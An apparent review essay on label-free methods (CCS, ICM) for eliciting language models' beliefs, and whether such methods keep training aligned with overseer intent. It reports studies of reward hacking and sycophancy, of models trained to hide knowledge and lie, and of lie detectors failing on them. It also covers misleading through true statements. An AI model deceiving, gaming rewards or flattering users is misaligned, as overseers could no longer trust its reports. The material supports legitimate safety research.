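| Reward hacking, such as gaming a test | 63% |
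| Relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy, by confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks took many different forms. When the researchers trained models on their own most likely answers, without selection or revision, sycophancy barely changed. It rose by 7.8 points on average when the models revised their answers first, which suggests that the extra steps caused the increase.

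The effect also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in pretrained Llama models but had almost no net effect on the versions already trained to follow instructions. This matters for ICM, which starts from pretrained models. However, all of these models were already sycophantic before consistency training. In earlier studies, two of the same methods reinforced good behaviour in ordinary models. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, though they expect it to be a stable behaviour, like sycophancy.

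### Failing without anyone noticing

An overseer with correct labels for a task can measure how well a label-free method works, but has less need for it. The method is most useful where no such labels exist, and there it may fail without any visible sign. Canavan and colleagues call this silent failure. Their example is a method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method sorted cases by the wrong feature, people might not find out until something went badly wrong.

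The method's own scores may not reveal the problem. He and colleagues found that a reward for agreeing with the majority answer can keep rising while accuracy falls. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the majority answers became steadily less accurate before the model's performance dropped sharply, and that training became stable when the researchers excluded the incorrect majority answers. Detecting the decline and excluding those answers both required correct labels, so the paper proposes acquiring some during training.

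Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets with the same difficulties as the intended use. That should expose weaknesses that don't show up on GSM8K, but they warn that a method could pass all of their tests and still fail on a real task because of a difficulty nobody anticipated.

Wen, who led the work on ICM, is more optimistic. In a forum comment, he argues that unsupervised elicitation could work on tasks beyond human ability, and that researchers can find another way to get objective answers for some of these tasks. The author-gender task is a modest example, since the bloggers themselves supplied the answers. An overseer looking for wrongdoing that people can't detect may have no comparable answers to check against.

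## Whether what is recovered is the model's belief

When a probe's answers match the golden labels, the probe may be tracking what is true, what the model takes to be true, what the model expects people to say, or what a character in the text believes. The same goes for labels a model produces for itself. All four give the same answer to "Are cats mammals?", so a score on such questions can't distinguish them.

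An invented example shows how popular belief, what a model has learned, the truth, and the belief of a character in the prompt can all differ. A company started in Paris, and most people still think its head office is there. The trade press reported a move to Lyon, and a model learned this in pretraining. After the model's training data ended, the company moved to Marseille. The prompt contains a story in which Alice is convinced that the head office is in Nice.

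| "The head office is in ..." | True | The model takes it to be true | People would say so | Alice believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lyon | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paris | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nice | No | No | No | Yes |

A probe would have a CCS loss of zero if it reproduced any one of these columns and gave the opposite answer to each negated statement. Golden labels would match the column headed "True". The model has no record of the move to Marseille, so a method that read its belief perfectly would answer "Lyon" and be marked wrong against those labels. The human simulator would answer "Paris", and a probe that followed Alice's opinion, as some did with film reviews, would answer "Nice".

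Some of a probe's errors may therefore occur because the model is mistaken and the probe reads its belief correctly. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes probes trained on ordinary true and false statements and then applied to answers the model had written itself. The probes' outputs could differ from whether an answer was actually correct, but they helped predict whether the model would take the answer back, as one would expect if the probes tracked the model's own belief.

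### Four conditions for a belief

A researcher can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change all of a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks statements as true or false. They propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

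Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. The reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that true beliefs would help explain why it performs well. Philosophers interpreting a speaker of an unknown language similarly start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining. But accuracy can only be tested on settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

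Coherence means that the state obeys logic and probability. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't. The state must also apply to compound sentences and stay the same under rewording, so the model should be equally confident that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and that "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check coherence without knowing any answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either odd or even, so the probabilities the model assigns to the two should add up to one.

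Uniformity means that the same way of reading the model's state works across topics, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition. A model that tracked truth differently for each topic would still have beliefs in some sense, but a method for reading its beliefs about one topic would not work for another.

Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output. In an earlier paper, the two philosophers explained the need for this condition with a story about an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into correct answers that have no effect on what the model does.

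Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief by changing its activations. Suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Such tests are harder to design for belief than for grammar. Changing a noun from plural to singular should turn "are" into "is", but the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would use them differently.

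### Probes that failed on "not"

The experiments in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) show why a probe's accuracy is not enough to conclude that it recovers a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30b and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method, which trains a small neural network, the probe, on the model's activations for statements labelled true or false. These statements covered subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and few contained negations. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers.

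| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would misclassify the negation of every fact it classified correctly, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. These probes did better than that but worse than chance. Even the probes trained on the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies were only slightly better than chance on negated facts.

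CCS can also have this problem, even though it trains on negation directly. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs made of a plain statement and its negation. The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, far below the 0.20 of a probe that always outputs 0.4, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe had mostly learned which sentence contained the negation. It gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 or 0.99, and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01.

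Subtracting each group's average should have prevented this but did not. One reason may be that the published figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units. The subtraction removes the difference between the groups' averages, which a linear probe could otherwise use, but a more flexible probe can still use other differences, such as how widely each group spreads. Levinstein and Herrmann say that the other versions they tried gave similar results.

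The choice of layers probably affected the results too. All three layers were among the last nine of the model's 60, and later work with other models found directions in the middle layers that work for both plain and negated sentences. The experiments are strong evidence that a probe can be accurate on one kind of sentence without having found a belief, but weaker evidence that LLaMA had no belief for a probe to find.

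### How CCS and ICM measure up

CCS averaged 71% accuracy in the 2022 tests, and ICM came close to golden labels on school mathematics. But these scores come from settled questions, on which the four candidates mostly agree.

CCS trains probes to follow only one coherence rule, and some probes broke even that rule on new questions. ICM's labels are more consistent, but partly because Wen and colleagues built a step into the algorithm that repairs inconsistencies.

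A model's raw answers can be much less consistent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label, they asked the model whether two statements were true, one that the label applied and one that it did not. The model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs, judging by its probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.29 on average, and the error was no smaller where the model was more confident. When the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the average error was 0.12 and tended in the opposite direction.

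ICM also relies on next-word probabilities, but it gives the model many worked examples, which Qwen did not have here, so this result does not measure the quality of ICM's labels. It does show that repairing contradictions can produce a consistent set of labels even when the model's own answers are inconsistent. It is unclear which of the two sets of probabilities, if either, expresses the model's belief. This problem may be smaller in larger models, which gave more consistent answers to questions about what they believed in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

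The evidence that CCS meets the uniformity condition is mixed. Its probes transferred well between the datasets used in 2022, but later studies found that the best direction changes with the layer, the task and the wording of the prompt. The condition is hard to apply to ICM because the method produces labels without identifying any internal state behind them. Some of those labels, such as predictions of Nigerians' opinions, don't express the model's own view.

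The CCS loss depends only on the activations, so a direction could have a low loss even if changing the activations along it had no effect on the model's output. ICM starts from the model's output, so its labels reflect something that influences at least how the model continues "I think this claim is". The same thing may not influence its behaviour in other situations, and fine-tuning the model on the labels can't show whether it does, because the training changes that behaviour.

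Economists have long judged methods of eliciting beliefs by how well the stated beliefs predict actions. With people, stating a belief can influence the action that follows. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) avoids this by asking a model for its beliefs in one conversation and observing its actions in another. A researcher could compare ICM's labels with what the untrained model does when a task depends on the answer.

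Such comparisons may have become more useful as models improved. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough for descriptions of their beliefs to predict what they do, and that early models often did not behave this coherently. This makes it more reasonable to look for beliefs in current models, but a belief that predicts behaviour could still come from a role the model is playing.

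### Burns's case for finding the model's own view

In the essay that accompanied the CCS paper in 2022, Burns accepted that consistency alone would not identify a model's beliefs. He argued that it could narrow the search enough for other label-free tests to finish the job. The argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable model will represent whether a statement is true, even if no person knows.
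2. It will consistently represent only a few other features that behave like truth, such as what a person would say.
3. A method like CCS can find and list them all.
4. Label-free tests can pick out the model's own view from the list.

Burns supported the claim that models will represent truth with a thought experiment in which a prompt contains several questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue with more correct answers, which would require it to detect that the answers so far are true. But Burns acknowledged that a model's knowledge might have no connection to language. MuZero, an AI system that learned to play board games, has superhuman concepts but no words for them.

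Levinstein and Herrmann defend part of this claim against critics who hold that a system that only predicts words can't track truth. They argue that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people track truth anyway because it is useful. This shows that such a system could track truth, but not that it does. The thought experiment itself also has a problem, because the model could explain the correct answers by supposing that an exceptionally knowledgeable author wrote them. It would then represent what that author would say, which is a character's belief, even if it draws on everything the model knows.

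Burns expected a model to have few truth-like features, because it has little use for working out what Bill Gates would think of every statement unless the prompt mentions him. He imagined having to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even 1,024 might be manageable. Farquhar and colleagues instead predicted in 2023 that more sophisticated methods would still produce false positives, such as simulations of what other people or entities know. Their Alice experiments fit this prediction. Ordinary documents are also full of opinions, so Burns's exception for people mentioned in the prompt could cover a great deal of text.

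Levinstein and Herrmann add that many combinations of properties behave like truth under negation. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

The probabilities of "$x$ is true and commonly believed" and its denial add up to 1, just as those of $x$ and "not $x$" do. Many candidates for what is recovered are therefore logically possible. Burns's claim was about which of them a model computes, and only experiments can settle that.

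To list the features, Burns suggested finding one with CCS and then searching for others whose answers are uncorrelated with it. This avoids counting twenty orthogonal probes with nearly the same accuracy as twenty features, which is one problem with running CCS repeatedly. But on ordinary questions, the truth and what people say are almost perfectly correlated, so the search would find one and reject the other. To find both, a researcher would need questions on which they often differ, and choosing those questions takes some knowledge of where people are wrong.

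For the last step, Burns relied mainly on Beth Barnes's test, which is to look for confidence where people would be unsure. But people are often confident when they are wrong, as most would be about the company in Paris. A confident probe also doesn't show that the model is confident, because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, training pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. For example, if a probe gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4, the confidence loss is 0.16, and changing the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers it to 0.0001.

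Burns also considered a model with one feature for its own view and another for what a misaligned AI would say, both of which could be confident on the same questions. He conjectured that a simulated liar must keep track of its lies in order to tell them. If so, the questions on which the two features disagree should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from those of the model's own view. He assumed that the liar would not know about the test. The conjecture also fails if a model can learn to give false answers without representing them as false, and experiments with trained liars suggest that this can happen.

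### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of label-free and supervised probes on models whose output and knowledge differ. They created these "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks. In the addition task, the model accepts 274 + 355 = 629 if the prompt mentions Alice, but accepts 274 + 355 = 729 if the prompt mentions Bob, whose sums are right except that the first digit is one too high.

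In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applied it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. A probe trained on Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts had 0.87. The researchers measured how much of this gap each method recovered.

| Method | Training examples | Gap recovered |
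|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| Top principal component | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

The supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, so the models still represented much of what they had learned to misreport. CCS also found some of it, but did much worse when trained on the hard and untrustworthy cases, even though being able to train on them is supposed to be the advantage of a label-free method. It did best when the researchers restricted its training to easy questions and truthful contexts, and choosing those is a form of supervision. They also used labels to orient the probes and select a layer.

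CCS was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers mixed ten or more phrasings of each task for one of the models, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while the share for the supervised probe on contrast pairs fell from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct brought CCS back up to 52%.

The label-free probes did have the advantage that if they worked well on Alice's easy questions, they almost always worked on Bob's hard ones too. Supervised probes were less predictable, because in later layers some switched to Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues concluded that a supervised method with the same tendency to ignore context might be the best option.

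These results show that the successful probes did not simply track what the character in the prompt would say, since they would then have given Bob's answers. They don't show that the probes found what the model takes to be true, because Alice is always right and a probe for what she would say would score just as well. Bob's errors also follow simple rules that the model learned from examples, and making them does not benefit the model.

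### Models trained to lie

A closer test needs a model that knows something and conceals it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the fact was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. The continuation often revealed the fact, and the method required no access to activations.

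A model built to deceive is lying only if it holds the belief it denies. One that learned to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of openly available models built to deceive and found limited evidence that they held the relevant beliefs. For instance, the model that was supposed to believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

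The researchers therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One reasons that the user is female and translates "I went" into French as "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, and does so. The researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. In tests on unfamiliar tasks, the belief carried over in 60% of cases for the gender models built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% for those built on Qwen 3.6.

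Cooney and colleagues tried three detectors that learn from labelled examples of honesty and lying. The first is a probe that reads the model's activations during the answer, the second is a probe that reads them when the model replies to "Did you lie?", and the third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

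| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

For both probes, the AUROC fell less than the balanced accuracy. They still ranked many lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. The causes of the decline also differed. The probe on the answer and the unrelated questions did poorly even when the model was only prompted, not trained, to keep the user's gender secret, so this kind of lie may be unlike the ones they were trained on. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

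Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That score overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues describe this as a circularity, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can already detect.

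Labels from the right situations can help a great deal, as they did in Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival. But an overseer who suspects a model of lying usually has no labels from the conversations in which it lies. Whether a detector works can also depend on the details of its design. On one test in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), directions computed by contrasting different personas, without training on labelled lies, had an AUROC of 0.15 or 0.89 at the same layer, depending on the personas. A probe trained on labelled data scored 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40.

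A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models do this reliably. If the system guarding the diamond answered a question about theft with "The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal", that statement could be true even after the diamond was gone, and a perfect truth probe would mark it as true. The overseer would have to ask specifically whether the diamond is still there and apply the probe to the answer.

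Cooney and colleagues tested no label-free probes, so their results do not show how well CCS would work on models with verified hidden beliefs. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors, and their models learned to lie from examples written under instructions. A model that learned to deceive through ordinary training might represent its lies differently and might not mention them in its reasoning.

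ICM would face a further difficulty because it builds its labels from a model's own answers, and a capable model can lie consistently. Wen and colleagues apply it to pretrained models, which have not yet learned to please or mislead an overseer. Using pretrained models removes one motive for false answers, but these models may lack the belief in question. For example, Cooney and colleagues' models learned their secrets in fine-tuning, so the pretrained versions would not have them.

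## Whether the target moves from the overseer's intent to the model's truth

When developers train a model without human labels, something other than the overseer's marks has to determine which answers it learns to give. The target of training could be any of four things:

- the overseer's labels, meaning the marks a person actually gives
- the overseer's intent, meaning what the person is asking for, or would endorse if they knew the relevant facts
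- the model's concept of the task, meaning whatever the model has learned to associate with words such as "true" or "more helpful"
- the truth, meaning how things are regardless of what anyone thinks

On easy questions, all four usually agree. In the invented cases below, they don't.

| Question | Overseer's label | Overseer's intent | Model's concept | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? (The overseer thinks it is Sydney.) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
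| Is this proof correct? (Neither the overseer nor the model notices an error.) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Which poem is better? (The overseer loves poems about the sun.) | The one about the sun | The one about the sun | The better-crafted one | No agreed fact |
| Is it rude to arrive late for dinner? (Nobody minds in the overseer's country.) | No | No | Yes, if most of its training text comes from places where people mind | Depends on local custom |

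The argument that label-free methods change the target rests on four claims:

1. Without labels, the overseer's judgement no longer determines which answers count as right.
2. The model's own concept of the task determines this instead.
3. That concept expresses what the model believes.
4. What the model believes tracks the truth.

If all four claims hold, an overseer who gives up labels is training a model to act on the truth as the model sees it, rather than to do what people want. In the comments on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, the researcher mentoring the follow-up work described a similar aim, saying that ICM, like CCS, targets an AI's "true belief" in areas without correct labels. The researcher also wanted to see whether ICM still works when an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

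### The human choices that remain

Nobody marks the individual training examples in a label-free method, but people still make most of the other decisions.

| Human input | Example |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | People wrote most of the text from which a model learns what "helpful" means |
| Choice of questions | A survey study leaves out questions with a five-point answer scale |
| Wording of the task | "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" |
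| Consistency rules | Two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct |
| Layer and settings | Researchers choose the layer for CCS and the weight $\alpha$ for ICM |
| The true side | Researchers use labels to decide which side of a CCS probe means "true" |
| Checking | Researchers score the finished method against golden labels |

Some of these choices mainly affect how well a method works. For example, Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS varied considerably between layers, but choosing a layer doesn't specify what "helpful" means.

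Other choices also help determine what the labels are about. For their international survey, Mahbub and colleagues kept 180 questions that had complete answers for all 13 countries. They excluded five-point scales because merging "strongly agree" with "agree" would have skewed the results, and keeping them separate would have made it harder to say which answers contradict each other. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that the survey represents a country's values only through questions with two or three possible answers.

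Human judgement affects which label-free methods researchers keep, even if none of them uses it in training, because researchers score the methods against golden labels. They drop methods that disagree with the labels, including any that correctly report a model's unconventional beliefs.

Computer vision researchers have faced the same issue with models that learn from unlabelled images. In *Position*, Lao (2026) argues that training without labels can still involve human supervision. An image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle on the right, and photographers tend to put the main object in the centre. Many training methods depend on such habits because they assume that two altered copies of a photo show the same thing. Flipping a photo left to right is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. One family of models performed worse on a standard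 object-recognition test when its developers added more generic images to the training data.

One could reply that the word "unsupervised" was never meant to exclude human choices, since all machine learning involves them. Lao accepts that learning without assumptions is impossible and argues that researchers should therefore state their assumptions. He proposes a short checklist covering, among other things, which pretrained models a method uses, how people selected the data, and whether anyone tuned the method on the test data.

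For language models, such a list would also show whose judgement each input reflects. The overseer supplies the task sentence and the consistency rules, while the pretraining text comes from a very large number of people who never heard of the task. Removing labels therefore reduces the overseer's influence relative to theirs.

### A taste for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one experiment to make ICM fail. They imagined an overseer who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and used prompts and filters to ensure that exactly one poem in each pair, the correct answer, contained the word "sun". The only instruction they gave the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama was to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

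The researchers' explanation is that the preference is not salient to the model, because its understanding of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Llama can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but it does not connect that word with "better". Labels that always favoured the poem with the sun would be highly coherent, since they follow a simple rule that a model could learn from examples. Labels that always favoured the other poem would be too, and ICM cannot determine from the task which rule the overseer has in mind.

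This supports the claim that a model's own concepts take the place of the missing labels, at least in that an unstated preference has no influence. It is weaker evidence that label-free methods work against the overseer, because a person judging the poems with the same instruction would also have guessed at random. The overseer could have fixed this by writing "poems that mention the sun are better" in the prompt, or by labelling a few pairs. Wen and colleagues report neither variation, but the survey experiments show that naming a group of people in the prompt can steer ICM towards views the model would not otherwise give.

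The score also doesn't show what the labels followed instead. They could have tracked rhythm, length, or nothing in particular, as long as it was unrelated to the sun. A commenter on the same forum post who was replicating ICM used it to label a set of everyday moral dilemmas, then asked the model to explain the labels. The commenter compared the result to principal component analysis, because the labels seemed to follow a major source of variation in the dilemmas. The model's explanation may have been inaccurate, but the comparison suggests that labels could follow such a source of variation when the prompt doesn't clearly specify what to look for.

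Even when the prompt is clear, the model's concept of the task may not determine the answers. In experiments by Canavan and colleagues, most methods sorted political statements by their politics when the prompt asked about factual correctness. They picked up a property that was more prominent than either the one the overseer meant or the one the model associates with the words "factually correct".

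The model's concept may also differ from its belief, and researchers have yet to show that either ICM or CCS finds what a model takes to be true. The belief itself can be wrong, as in the table's example of the faulty proof. So an overseer who drops labels may lose some influence over the target and still not get the truth.

### When the overseer wants the truth

For factual questions, an overseer's intent is usually consistent with the truth, but the argument for a change of target also assumes that the two conflict. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia wants the right answer, "Canberra", even if they mistakenly believe it is Sydney and would have labeled that answer correct. A method that ignores their label and returns "Canberra" serves them better than one that learns from the label.

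Wen and colleagues present label-free elicitation as a way to make models follow human intent. They worry that training on human feedback could lead models to tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong. In their conclusion, they write that new algorithms are needed so that more capable models "still act in accordance with human intent".

They also don't propose to leave the model to itself. Their suggestion is to combine ICM with a constitution, a written set of principles for how a model should behave:

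1. People write the principles.
2. For each principle, ICM labels which of two responses follows it more closely.
3. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, and the reward model to train the assistant.
4. People check whether the model interprets the principles as they intended, if necessary with AI tools that help them judge difficult cases.

Suppose one of the principles is "Do not mislead the user", and a response about a medicine is accurate but leaves out a serious side effect. ICM might label this response as following the principle because every sentence in it is true. An overseer reading a sample of the labels could notice this and add that leaving out important facts also counts as misleading. This would correct how the model reads the principle without the overseer having to label thousands of responses.

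This division of labour is appealing because people are often better at saying what they want than at judging whether a complicated answer provides it. But the check has the same limit as the training labels in the SmartVault example. People can compare the model's interpretation with their own only on cases they understand. Two interpretations of "misleading" could agree on all of those cases and differ when the deception is too subtle for anyone to see.

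Wen and colleagues suggest in their ethics statement that people need not lose control, because ICM can be combined with constitutions, and they cite their assistant experiment as support. That experiment used a single sentence saying that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another. It shows that ICM can work from a short description of broad qualities, which probably appear many times in the model's training text. A long constitution with unusual or conflicting principles would be a harder test, closer to the poems about the sun.

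### Judging helpfulness and morality

For questions about values, it is less clear what the truth would be. The correct answers for Alpaca are the majority views of four people. There is no further fact about helpfulness beyond these views, at least none that the benchmark could measure. If ICM's label differed from the majority view because it reflected something useful that all four people had missed, it would be scored as an error.

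Someone also has to decide which questions have a correct answer. To find out how well a method could do on their mixture of school mathematics and political claims, Canavan and colleagues labelled the political claims "indeterminate" and trained a probe on the labels to give those claims a probability of 0.5. The label-free methods were trained without these labels, and their outputs were about as confident on politics as on arithmetic. "The model's truth" is a misleading name for those confident political answers, because the researchers themselves treated the questions as having no correct answer.

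Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on moral judgements with four pretrained models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. They first used 2,024 examples from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by crowdworkers. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, which was better than asking the pretrained models directly or using their chat versions, even when those had many worked examples in the prompt. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

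They then used 1,024 examples from each of four parts of ETHICS, a benchmark based on different moral frameworks. In the commonsense part, the model judges whether an action is clearly wrong, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. In the deontology part, it judges whether an excuse is reasonable, and in the justice part, whether a claim to deserve something is reasonable. In the utilitarian part, it picks the more pleasant of two experiences. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy from zero-shot prompting to ICM.

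| Part of ETHICS | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 65% to 86% | – | 67% to 96% |
| Deontology and justice (approximate) | 58% to 80% | under 80% to 94% | – |
| Utilitarianism | 52% to 60% | 76% to 82% | 49% to 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have moral reasoning abilities that label-free methods can draw out, and suggest that the utilitarian part is harder because it requires weighing consequences. It may also be harder because its answers depend more on taste. One item compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggles and smiles and another in which he gets tired enough to nap without whining. An older sibling who wanted some quiet might find the second more pleasant.

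The accuracy figures measure agreement with particular groups of people. The Norm Bank paper describes the dataset as a record of participants' views, not a prescription of what is right. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the benchmark excludes items on which too few of them agreed. Some of the longer commonsense cases came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, so similar cases and verdicts may have been in the models' pretraining data. High accuracy therefore means that ICM can recover a broad consensus among these people. It doesn't show what ICM would do where people disagree, or where most of them are wrong.

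A third experiment combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as women or poor people, to make 8,094 statements. The pretrained models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of cases on average, their chat versions in 9.85%, and ICM in 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But a model that answered "True" to every statement would make no errors on this test, and mutual predictability on its own favours giving every example the same label. Some of the improvement could come from that tendency.

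The same experiment illustrates how truth and values can conflict. Each statement had two versions, such as "poor people have the right to own property" and "poor people should have the right to own property". All the models made fewer errors on the second version. The researchers suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. But the first version can also be read as a description of the world, which is false wherever a government denies the right. A model that reported its belief about the world might answer "False" and be marked as biased. An overseer who wants the model to support equal rights and an overseer who wants a factual report need different answers to the same sentence, and only a clearer task description can specify which answer to give.

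### Whose values the model supplies

If a question has no agreed answer, a researcher can ask what a particular group would say. *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a thesis from George Washington University, uses ICM in this way. Examples labelled by ICM gave 81.93% accuracy in predicting the survey answers of American political groups, compared with 81.03% for examples with golden labels. In predicting which chatbot response different kinds of user prefer, accuracy was 77.37% with ICM labels and 77.97% with golden labels. The published study by Mahbub and colleagues found nearly the same results.

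How most Republicans answered a poll is a matter of fact, so what the model believes to be true here is a belief about other people's values. The overseer chooses which people's values the question is about.

Mahbub and colleagues relate ICM to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical idea that people justify their moral views by adjusting their principles and their judgements of particular cases until they all fit together. On this view, a description of someone's values is valid because its parts support one another, and whether each answer is right on its own matters less. This fits their finding that coherence made labels more useful.

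Their results also suggest a limit to this idea. Adding four real answers greatly improved the predictions for Nigeria but lowered the coherence score. Accuracy for Indonesia and Britain also rose as coherence fell. A model can have a coherent stereotype of a country, and a search for coherence may reinforce that stereotype. In reflective equilibrium, by contrast, people revise their own views and can reject the result.

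Political independents are another difficult case. Party membership predicts people's opinions on some issues, but independents may have little in common, which could explain why ICM's examples helped little in predicting their opinions. A method that looks for one consistent set of opinions is poorly suited to a group without one. The scoring also hides some of the disagreement within groups, because it counts a country's most common answer as the correct one. If 51% of people say yes and 49% say no, a model that always answers "yes" gets full marks.

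Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds patterns in text, which are only a proxy for people's actual values. Countries with little presence on the internet may be represented so badly that the model gets their majority opinion wrong. An overseer who relies on a model's concept of what is good is relying on whatever people happened to write.

The choice of pretrained model can matter too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-word answer. Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same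 developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

To see whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "friends" and "love"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The pretrained versions of a small Llama and a small Gemma model showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, so the difference was present before any training on human preferences.

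Christian and colleagues also looked for the words that best distinguish the two families. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

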